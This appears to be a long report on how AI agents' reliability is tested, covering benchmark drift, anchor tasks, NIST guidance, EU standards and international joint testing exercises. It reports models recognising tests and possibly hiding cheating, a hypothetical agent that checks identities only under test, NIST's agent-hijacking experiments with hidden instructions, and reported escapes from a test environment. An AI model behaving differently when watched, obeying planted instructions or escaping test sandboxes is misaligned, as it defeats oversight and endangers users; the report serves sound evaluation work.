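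An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with real customers. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. METR gives no figure for how often this happened, and the observation does not show that the model behaved better as a result. But METR is concerned that if a later model showed much less cheating and deception, it might have learned to avoid detection rather than improved.

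Test recognition matters most for rule violations. An airline's agent that checks identities only when a customer looks like part of a test would pass every test and still let thieves into real accounts. Testers can make recognition harder by replaying real requests, with personal data removed, through tools that look and respond like the real ones. They can also compare the violation rate in the test with the rate in early supervised use. If the provider gives them access to the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR, they can count how often the reasoning mentions a test. A low count is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

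### Why old results stop being comparable

Even a sound result can go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed a model's weights without changing its name. Aggregators, which pass requests on to several providers, could by default serve versions of a model with different numerical precision under the same name. OpenAI also removed an option from its interface for two models, which broke several scaffolds. A test run while they were broken could have shown a sudden loss of reliability that had nothing to do with the model's ability.

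Dated version names help if providers keep each version unchanged. To check this, testers can rerun a small set of private tasks every week and include an open model whose weights they store themselves. If the stored model's score changes as well, the cause is probably the tools, the environment or the scoring, because its weights have stayed the same.

Freezing the environment removes another source of change. Testers can save copies of the airline's database, policy and tools, and give every agent the same copies. Websites are harder to freeze because a saved copy soon differs from the live site. A frozen test suits comparisons between agents, but it can't show whether an agent still works after its environment changes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time, so that users notice if an agent becomes less reliable. The airline needs both kinds of test, with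 their results reported separately.

Benchmarks also become too easy. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Less than six months later, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so the benchmark can barely distinguish it from a better model.

In January 2026, METR (2026) made several such changes at once to how it estimates time horizons. It enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. It also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute had developed. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with the new tasks and software. By its next progress report, METR (2026) already considered the larger set nearly saturated.

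In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A ten-hour horizon could therefore have become eight hours without any new runs. Comparing an older model's uncorrected horizon with a newer model's corrected one would have understated the progress between them.

METR made such mistakes easier to avoid by publishing its raw data and analysis code. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also keeps the results of the old and new versions available side by side. But METR changed its tasks and software together in January, so a tester would have to run the same models on the old tasks with the new software to separate the effects of the two changes.

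### Linking an old test to a new one

The most direct way to connect two versions of a test is to run old agents on the new version. This becomes impossible when a provider withdraws the model an agent uses. Testers can prepare for that by including some of the same tasks, known as anchor tasks, in both versions.

Suppose agent J scored 80% on an airline's 2026 test and is no longer available. Agent K scored 75% on the 2027 test. The two tests share 40 anchor tasks, on which J scored 70% and K scored 80%. K is therefore probably the better agent, and its lower total suggests the new test is harder.

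The log-odds scale that NIST demonstrated in AI 800-3 gives an estimate of how J would have done on the new test. K's advantage on the anchor tasks is

ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.54

K's 75% on the new test corresponds to log-odds of 1.10. Subtracting 0.54 leaves 0.56, or about 64% for J. The calculation assumes that the gap between the agents is the same on the anchor tasks as on the rest of the test.

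The ten-point difference is also very uncertain. If each agent attempted each of the 40 tasks once and the results were independent, its standard error would be 9.6 points. More anchor tasks and repeated runs would help. The anchors should cover the same types of request as the whole test and a similar range of difficulty. They also have to stay private, because leaked anchors would make every newer agent look better than it is. If one anchor suddenly becomes much easier for all new agents while the others don't, testers should check whether it has leaked and consider dropping it.

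Anchors can also be models or scaffolds. On HAL, nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and one scaffold is shared by eight of the benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues used these overlaps to estimate each model's general ability. Their estimates agreed better with the rankings on four other benchmarks than HAL's simple averages did (an average rank correlation of 0.79 instead of 0.46), although each check covered only 6 to 20 models. They warn that a statistical model can produce a number even when two groups of results have nothing in common, but that number rests on the model's assumptions rather than on data.

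### Expiry dates and retesting

Hsu and colleagues propose giving every reliability claim an expiry date and a list of changes that end it sooner. They distinguish changes that invalidate the whole claim, changes that require a partial retest, and changes that don't matter.

For the airline, a new model would invalidate the claim because it could affect every result. If the airline added a tool for hotel vouchers, testers could rerun the tasks that might use it and a sample of the others, in case the agent now chose the wrong tool. If the airline gave the agent wider permissions, testers would need to check again for rule violations, even if accuracy stayed the same. A new logo on the website would not require new tests unless the agent read the page as an image.

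Some changes affect many agents at once. Several large banks let employees build agents on a shared platform that controls the available tools and permissions. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate claim for the platform, which sets the limits for all its agents. If someone showed that an agent could exceed those limits, every claim that relied on them would become invalid. Without the platform claim, a bank would have to discover the same fault separately in thousands of agents.

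An expiry date is still necessary because providers may not announce every change. The right period depends on how fast the agent's surroundings change and how serious a failure would be, so it should be set along with the threshold for each use. The protocol can require testers to state the period and the reasons for it.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard as a working attempt

HAL addressed many of these problems on a large scale. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, for about $40,000. Before that, even well-known models were difficult to compare, because researchers had tested four or more of these nine with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

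The team wrote a common test harness that accepts almost any scaffold, as long as it can receive a task and return an answer in a standard form. The harness spreads runs across hundreds of virtual machines, which cut testing time from weeks to hours. It records every model call and its tokens and cost. It also keeps the benchmark's software separate from the agent's, so the two can use conflicting versions of the same program.

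With the help of the saved records, the team found that a scaffold from τ-bench's official code contained actual tasks from the benchmark as examples. The team had already paid for the tests but had to exclude the results, which might still be on the leaderboard if the records had not been saved.

HAL is less useful for measuring reliability because many of its results come from a single run and its main leaderboard ranks agents by accuracy and cost. The same group therefore built a separate dashboard for the Princeton reliability study, which uses repeated runs and changed conditions. The team has paused adding new models to HAL while it works on reliability, and the top entries on HAL's front page all use models from 2025. A common harness makes testing cheaper, but somebody still has to pay for new runs, repair broken scaffolds and replace tasks that have become too easy.

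### The minimum record

A second laboratory can repeat a published test only if it knows how the first one ran it. The following record would cover the choices most likely to change the result.

| Part of the record | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version and provider, reasoning setting, temperature, scaffold code, prompts, tools, permissions and controls |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, tasks used, tasks left out and why, copies or versions of the environment, and any altered wordings or faults |
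| Runs | Dates, number of runs per task, retries, and discarded runs with the reason |
| Limits | Maximum tokens, steps, time and money, how often the agent reached each limit, and the date of the prices |
| Scoring | Scoring code, judge model and its instructions, manual corrections, and the rule for cheating |
| Results | Outcome, stated confidence, rule violations, tokens and full transcript for every run |
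| Interests | Who paid, who provided access, and who could review the report before publication |

The last row matters because outside testers often depend on the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

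Some organisations already publish much of this record. ARC Prize, for example, records each model's name, reasoning level and token limits. For its public tasks, it also releases the model's outputs, the time and cost of each test, and the score on every task.

With full transcripts, a second laboratory can apply a new scoring rule or look for missed violations even after the provider has withdrawn the model. To find out whether the agent would behave the same way again, the second laboratory has to rerun the test, which requires access to the same model version and the tasks. If the tasks are private, the first laboratory can share them under a confidentiality agreement and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, so that others can later confirm that both laboratories used the same test.

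## What NIST has published, and what it leaves open

Even full records from two laboratories are hard to compare if the laboratories followed different procedures. In the United States, the obvious body to write a common procedure is NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. By December 2026 it had published guidance, drafts and experiments that touch on most parts of a reliability test, but apparently no protocol for testing agents' reliability.

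### Voluntary guidance that can become binding

NIST cannot order a company to test its agent, or ban an agent that performs badly. When NIST asked for comments on agent security in January 2026, it cited its legal duties to support measurement research, develop best practices for AI and help industry improve product quality. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), a presentation from April, describes the agency's approach to international standards as industry-led, market-driven and voluntary.

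Voluntary guidance can become binding if a body with more power adopts it. For example, procurement rules require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. A government agency could likewise make a reliability protocol binding by requiring it in a contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, is working with NIST's AI centre on testing AI tools before agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that they plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would let the government test contractors' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. Reliability could be one of those factors,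 but GSA would need a way to measure it.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

Much of NIST's work on agents comes from one centre. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* calls it "recently renamed".

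The latest name follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to revise existing regulations, contracts or other documents.

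Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, rather than more powerful systems. Trump also told his science adviser to propose a new federal definition within 60 days, so the meaning could change. For now, the main effect is that buyers looking for NIST's guidance have to search under both terms. Drafts from before the order have numbers such as AI 800-2, while two from November are numbered SP 2400-102 and SP 2400-801. Mondaq warns that federal terminology may also diverge from international standards and state laws.

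NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The centre develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also assesses foreign systems, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

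Reliability is not on this list, but the centre also helps industry to develop voluntary standards, which could include a reliability protocol. NIST's mission is wider than the centre's, and its April presentation lists consistent measurement of "performance, reliability, and security" among its aims.

### One attack or twenty-five

The centre found early on that testing an agent with a single attempt can be misleading. NIST's *Technical Blog*, first published in January 2025, describes its experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five kinds of unwanted action, attacks succeeded on average 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25.

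The second figure resembles pass@k because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The airline, by contrast, needs its agent to resist every attempt.

The rise to 80% is also smaller than it would be if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. In that case, nearly every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. The agent must therefore have resisted some attacks consistently and others only part of the time, much as GPT-4o was more consistent on some τ-bench customer requests than on others.

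The centre also recommended looking at each kind of attack separately, because sending a harmless email does far less damage than stealing a user's files. It found that the success rate of known attacks did not reliably predict that of new ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. These figures are old and all involve an attacker, but an airline could use the same approach to study an agent's ordinary mistakes.

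### Questions about security

In a request for information published on 8 January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers questions such as how to assess the security of a particular agent, how to restrict what it can reach and how to undo its unwanted actions. The request does not set a test. It covers only agents that can change something outside themselves and excludes chatbots that do not act on their own, so Air Canada's chatbot would have been out of scope.

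In the background section, NIST mentions reliability only as something that security problems may undermine, so the Princeton researchers had to present unreliable agents as a security risk in their reply.

### The draft guide to benchmark tests

The NIST document closest to a general test procedure is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released the first draft on 30 January 2026, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI systems. Despite its title, it covers agents as well as models. It is voluntary, although DCOD's French-language article *Agents IA* (2026) said in its headline that NIST was imposing its first security standards.

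The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. In the first, testers define their objective and choose a benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that they should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. Automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, stable and easy to check, and less well when people take part or conditions keep changing. The airline's refund task therefore suits an automated benchmark better than a long negotiation with a customer would.

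In the second stage, testers design the protocol and run the evaluation. DCOD gives an example in which an agent may use up to 500,000 weighted input and output tokens, so that it can't win simply by using more computing power. The weights can reflect the higher price of output tokens. Testers should also record settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. To detect leaked tests, they can use canary strings, unique sequences of characters that a model should recognise only if it saw the test files during training.

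For the last stage, analysis and reporting, NIST asks testers to consider publishing results for each task as well as averages, and to qualify their claims. It treats releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour as emerging practices. Princeton University's comment on the draft discusses the practices for this stage in detail.

All this would help a reliability test, but the draft leaves the central choices open. Testers choose the number of runs per task, weighing it against the cost. NIST warns that prompt format and environment conditions can change the results, but the Princeton researchers say the draft provides no structured way to measure these effects. They also found nothing in it about asking agents how confident they are. The researchers were promoting their own framework, so they had reason to emphasise the gaps, though they praised the draft's overall structure.

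NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1) already treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for every other quality of a trustworthy system, as the Princeton researchers point out. The framework uses the traditional engineering definition of reliability, and AI 800-2 would be a natural place to turn that definition into a test.

Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by December. Other guidance already refers readers to the draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (2026), left tests of agents out of its own guidance. It referred readers to AI 800-2, among other sources, for agent reliability and related questions, but the draft makes repeated runs optional.

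This matters more if test results affect contracts or insurance. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance decisions, and asks NIST to address tests for certification. An insurer comparing two agents needs both sellers to have made the same testing choices, so a list of options is not enough.

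### Standards for connecting agents, and statistics for models

On 17 February 2026 the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative together with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it has three pillars:

- helping industry to develop standards for agents, and the United States to lead in international standards bodies
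- supporting open-source protocols for agents
- research on agent security and identity

"Protocols" here means rules that let agents and other software work together, not test procedures.

NIST gives reliability as one reason for the initiative, warning that companies may be slow to adopt agents without confidence in their reliability and common ways to connect them to other systems. But none of the pillars is specifically about measuring reliability. An agent could prove its identity, hold only the permissions it needs and connect to any airline's booking system, yet still refuse two of five identical refund requests.

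Industry could propose a reliability standard under the first pillar. The centre also planned meetings, starting in April, to hear what was holding back adoption in particular sectors. A bank or hospital that wanted a common test could have asked for one there.

Two days after the launch, NIST published AI 800-3. Its statistical models make it the agency's most useful text for analysing repeated runs. NIST lets testers choose their method and asks only that they state their assumptions, so AI 800-3 isn't a protocol. None of its examples include agents.

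### Checking an agent's citations

In April 2026 NIST presented software that checks an agent's output while the agent is still working. In the example, a research agent writes a report from a fixed set of documents. Only those documents count as evidence, so a checker can compare each claim with the passage the agent cites for it.

A language model checks the agent's report against written criteria. It checks whether the source supports each claim without contradicting it, and whether the agent has used evidence selectively or lost uncertainty, for example by changing "suggests" in the source to "proves". It also checks whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim, or whether the agent has turned a narrow finding into a broad one.

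These checks resemble a test for rule violations, except that the rules cover honest citation instead of an airline's refunds. They could measure how often an agent misuses its sources, but testers would first have to compare the checker's verdicts with people's, as they would for any judge.

NIST next plans to let the agent correct the problems that the checks find. This should improve the agent's reports, but it could make the results harder to interpret. The checks would become part of the agent's scaffold, so passing them would no longer be independent evidence that a report is sound. Testers would need a separate judge or human reviewers to tell whether the agent had improved or had only learned to pass the checks.

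### Hidden data and made-to-measure tests

In July 2026 NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which addresses leaked tests by keeping the test data hidden from developers so that they cannot train on it. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes two ways to take part. Organisations with specialist data can submit a dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on the task. Developers can submit a model and see how it compares with others on the same measures.

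A fair comparison of agents needs a neutral body that holds the tests and scores everyone in the same way. However, AITE began with models that interpret images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. To test the airline's agent, NIST would also have to provide a booking system, tools and a simulated customer, and reset them all before every run. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the programme began after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. A programme for agents would therefore also need strong barriers around its tests.

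NIST took a very different approach in August. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests of AI systems, including agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An airline could use the method to design a test that combines repeated refund requests with a trial among its own staff.

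This flexibility is useful to the airline, but it makes products hard to compare. Two airlines with different aims would design different tests, so their results could not be used to tell which has the more reliable agent. Including a common protocol in both tests could solve this, but NIST would have to write that protocol separately.

### The documents of November 2026

Three publications in November show NIST's focus at the end of the year. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. The report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, so a case like PocketOS's deleted database would fall within its scope. NIST plans further work on collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents.

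On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents and ways to protect them. The draft, SP 2400-102, defines terms that later guides can use, but does not set out a test of how well an agent does its job.

The draft of 24 November, SP 2400-801, is about measuring uplift, which is the help an AI system gives people beyond what they could do without it. Uplift differs from reliability, since an agent that often fails can still greatly help someone who checks its work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

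### How far the four kinds of test are covered

The table compares NIST's publications with the four parts of a reliability test. Its information on draft AI 800-2 comes largely from the Princeton researchers' description.

| Kind of test | Coverage | What NIST has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Partly covered | Number of runs as an optional setting (draft AI 800-2), statistics for inconsistent answers (AI 800-3), repeated hijacking attempts | A required number of runs and a standard measure of consistency |
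| Perturbations | Partly covered | Warnings about sensitivity to prompts and environments (draft AI 800-2), experiments with attacks | A fixed set of rewordings, altered tools and faults |
| Stated confidence | Absent | Nothing that asks agents for their chance of success | When and how to ask, and how to score the answers |
| Rule violations | Partly covered | Worst-case results and transcripts as emerging practices (draft AI 800-2), citation checks | Written rules, grades of severity and a way to validate judges |

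The confidence intervals in AI 800-3 measure the tester's uncertainty about a model's accuracy. They don't measure how confident an agent is that it has completed a task, so they don't fill the gap in the third row.

### Was it right to start with security?

NIST had good reasons to begin with security and with how agents connect to other systems. Consistency is no protection if an attacker has taken control of an agent, because the agent may then follow harmful instructions consistently. Work on identity and permissions can also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

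Adopting a reliability test early would also have been risky. When the Princeton researchers made their request in March 2026, they had tried their method on only two benchmarks. They later corrected the formula for outcome consistency in their preprint. If NIST had copied the original formula into a standard, every laboratory that followed the standard would have repeated the error.

But NIST's publications support the complaint that it has neglected failures that happen without an attacker. NIST calls reliability the basis of trustworthy AI and lists a lack of confidence in that reliability as an obstacle to adoption. Yet nine months after the launch of the Agent Standards Initiative, its new drafts were about attacks and uplift. The centre's first benchmark with Scale AI, FedScoop reports, consists of 600 chemistry questions that test how models handle requests that could serve good or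 harmful purposes. An airline couldn't use any of this to estimate how often its agent will refuse a valid refund when nobody is attacking it.

According to its introduction, as quoted by Princeton University, draft AI 800-2 focuses on measuring what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. This focus is a more likely reason for the draft's gaps than the priority given to security, because the draft is a general guide to measurement.

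NIST could require at least two runs of every task in the final AI 800-2. It published evidence in January 2025 that one attempt is not enough. Caution is easier to justify for other parts of a reliability test. Researchers still disagree about how an agent should respond to some faults, and it is unclear whether testers should ask before or after a task how confident the agent is.

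## What European, British and international bodies have done

NIST can recommend but not require repeated runs. The European Union legally requires some AI systems to perform consistently, but it has not yet adopted a way to measure consistency. A UK government institute has written testing software that laboratories in several countries use voluntarily.

### A duty without a measure

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help hire staff or run critical infrastructure. Article 15(1) (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*) requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and make their systems as resilient as possible to errors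 and faults.

"Consistently" may have a narrower meaning here than in the Princeton study. Suppose a hiring agent reads the same application five times and recommends the candidate three times. If the agent's accuracy stays at 60% every year, the provider could argue that it performs consistently throughout its lifecycle, though the candidate would probably disagree. A standard would have to settle whether the duty covers variation between identical runs as well as decline over time.

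The Act doesn't give a figure for "appropriate" either. Article 15(2) obliges the Commission to work with metrology (measurement science) authorities and other bodies to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", but not to produce a method itself. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses these provisions to help people who write standards and benchmarks connect the legal terms with machine-learning research.

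Many agents will never fall under Article 15. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines say that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The listed areas include employment, education and access to essential services, so a hiring agent would probably count as high-risk, but the airline's refund agent probably would not. Having a person involved does not change the classification.

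The draft guidelines also treat agents that coordinate linked actions as a single system if those actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among several agents. This is consistent with the argument for testing a whole deployment instead of its model, but the guidelines concern classification and do not set out a test.

### What a harmonised standard would add

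Harmonised standards are meant to show providers in advance what proof of an "appropriate" level of robustness is enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requests a standard, and the European standards organisations write it. Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. If the Commission finds that the finished standard reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

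From then on, authorities have to presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the system, but they bear the burden of proof. If a standard required, for example, ten runs per task and a certain consistency score, the provider of a hiring agent could run that test and rely on the result. Without the standard, the provider would also have to defend its choice of test.

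The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets the requirements). By December 2026 only one had appeared in the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, calls EN 18286:2026 the first harmonised standard to support the Act. The standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the quality management that Article 17 requires, which concerns how a provider organises its work, so a provider could comply and still sell an agent that gives different answers to identical requests.

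There was therefore no presumption of conformity for Article 15. Two other drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for public comment in May 2026. The second covers logging, and good logs would help anyone looking for rule violations. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site on quality and standards, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 under development. None appears to be a test protocol for agents, although a high-risk agent would have to meet the general standards like any other high-risk system.

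### More time, but a faster procedure

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties because neither companies nor the standards were ready. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows the same dates for the duties on accuracy and robustness.

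CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the AI standards can skip the vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the change exceptional and temporary, but the law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

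The first version of a reliability standard could still have contained the error in Princeton's original consistency formula, even if readers had found it during such an enquiry.

In September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request for standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says the pause will last until the public enquiry on the requested standards. A proposal for an agent test would have to wait, unless its supporters could present it as part of the requested work on accuracy and robustness.

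Outsiders may also struggle to see how the committee reaches its decisions. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Inspect, a shared tool without a legal standard

The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for building test harnesses. It sends tasks to a model or agent, handles errors, scores the results and records what happened. It comes with many public benchmarks. Inspect represents messages and tool calls from different developers' models in a common format, so one laboratory can send a test to another as code and read the records of the other's runs. METR is among its users.

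Laboratories that share a harness such as Inspect are standardising their tests in practice. They avoid many of the small differences that come from each writing their own, and they can find each other's mistakes more easily. But the tester still chooses the number of runs, the temperature, the prompts and the token limit, and nobody has to use Inspect or publish unfavourable results. If the software has a fault, all the laboratories that use it may get the same wrong answer and appear to confirm each other's results.

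A pilot in late 2024 shows how much the remaining choices matter. Government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, using both Inspect and Moonshot, a similar framework from Singapore. These are their results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions:

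| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 score (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, the institutes compared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and limited its output. After correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the US score. On SQuAD 2.0, the gap came from the extra work the US institute had put into its prompt, which was not an error. Whether that extra work is appropriate depends on the purpose of the test.

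The UK and US institutes reported error margins of only 0.4 and 0.3 points on SQuAD 2.0, although their scores were 9.4 points apart. These margins cover chance variation within one laboratory's procedure but not differences between procedures, so a reader who saw only one result would have been far too confident in it.

### Nine participants test agents together

The institutes belong to NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2025 the network published its third joint exercise, this time on agents. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The United States is also a member but is not listed as a participant, though the exercise used the US institute's version of one benchmark.

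*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of testing. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others a file contained hidden malicious instructions. A third group was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, for example because two contacts had the same name.

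The agents ran on two unnamed models, a large closed one (A) and a smaller open one (B). Agent A passed about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and agent B passed 14% to 35%. Each agent was run only once in each language, so these figures cannot show how consistent the agents were.

Passing also meant different things in different tasks. An agent passed some tasks by refusing a harmful request and others by completing an innocent one, so a less capable agent could fail an innocent task without doing any harm. It could also seem safe because it couldn't carry out an attacker's instructions. The Canadian team suspected this had happened in Farsi, where both agents often failed to use the translated tools, and predicted that agents would become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. The French team concluded that a single pass rate across all the tasks was extremely difficult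 to interpret.

Two other models judged the runs, and people from the participating institutes checked them. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of runs on average. They were usually too lenient. For example, people failed an agent that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. People also disagreed with each other, including on whether some tasks were malicious.

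Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so this strand compared languages and judgements more than laboratories. The national teams still sometimes reported different pass rates. For agent A in English, the Canadian chapter gives 57.1% and the French chapter 60%. The teams may have treated runs they couldn't assess differently, but Seah and colleagues don't explain the gap.

### What ten runs per task showed

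In the second strand, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested agents on cybersecurity problems. They used two open models, E and F, and two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They agreed on a baseline of ten runs per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and each then changed some of the settings.

On Intercode, agent E had mixed results across runs on 39 of the 79 tasks and agent F on 45, which a single run would not have shown. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, so the researchers saw little benefit in doing ten, although estimating pass^10 would still require ten. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k, but the airline would need pass^k.

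Changing the prompt had no significant effect in the analysis, which used the UK institute's HiBayES method. Removing one of the agent's tools also had no significant effect, because the agents usually found a workaround, such as running Python through the command line. A higher temperature reduced the success of one agent but not the other. Seah and colleagues identify the affected agent as E in their detailed results but as F in their key findings. The UK institute's summary also names F, so anyone who used it to choose a temperature would adjust the wrong agent.

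Some failures came from the test itself. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of agent E's failed runs and 40% of agent F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but their measured success rates may understate their ability.

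The main results group the runs by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute, so they help testers choose settings but do not establish whether three laboratories following the same instructions would get the same score. The 2024 pilot is better evidence on that question, although it did not involve agents.

### The network's guidance of 2026

In early 2026 the network listed points its members agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should state their objective, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and estimate their uncertainty. The members had not agreed on how to test whole AI systems instead of models, or on how much a reporting template should leave open.

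The network turned some of this into guidance for outside testers, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates to 24 July. The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends running each item several times but lets testers choose the number to fit their budget. It also advises them to keep full records, including those of the automated judge, and to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones.

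Two recommendations would be particularly useful in a reliability protocol. Testers should adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another, because otherwise they may fit the agent to the test. They should also score all models in the same way, even if they give each model a different prompt to get its best performance. Under this rule, the UK and US testers could both follow good practice on SQuAD 2.0 and still produce scores that are not comparable.

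The network says that many of these practices also apply to agents, which the guidance otherwise leaves out. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. Singapore's institute has already published a discussion of how to test whole systems, which covers realistic test environments, measures of both the outcome and how the system reached it, and a mix of fixed rules, judge models and human reviewers. The discussion could become the basis of a protocol but does not prescribe one.

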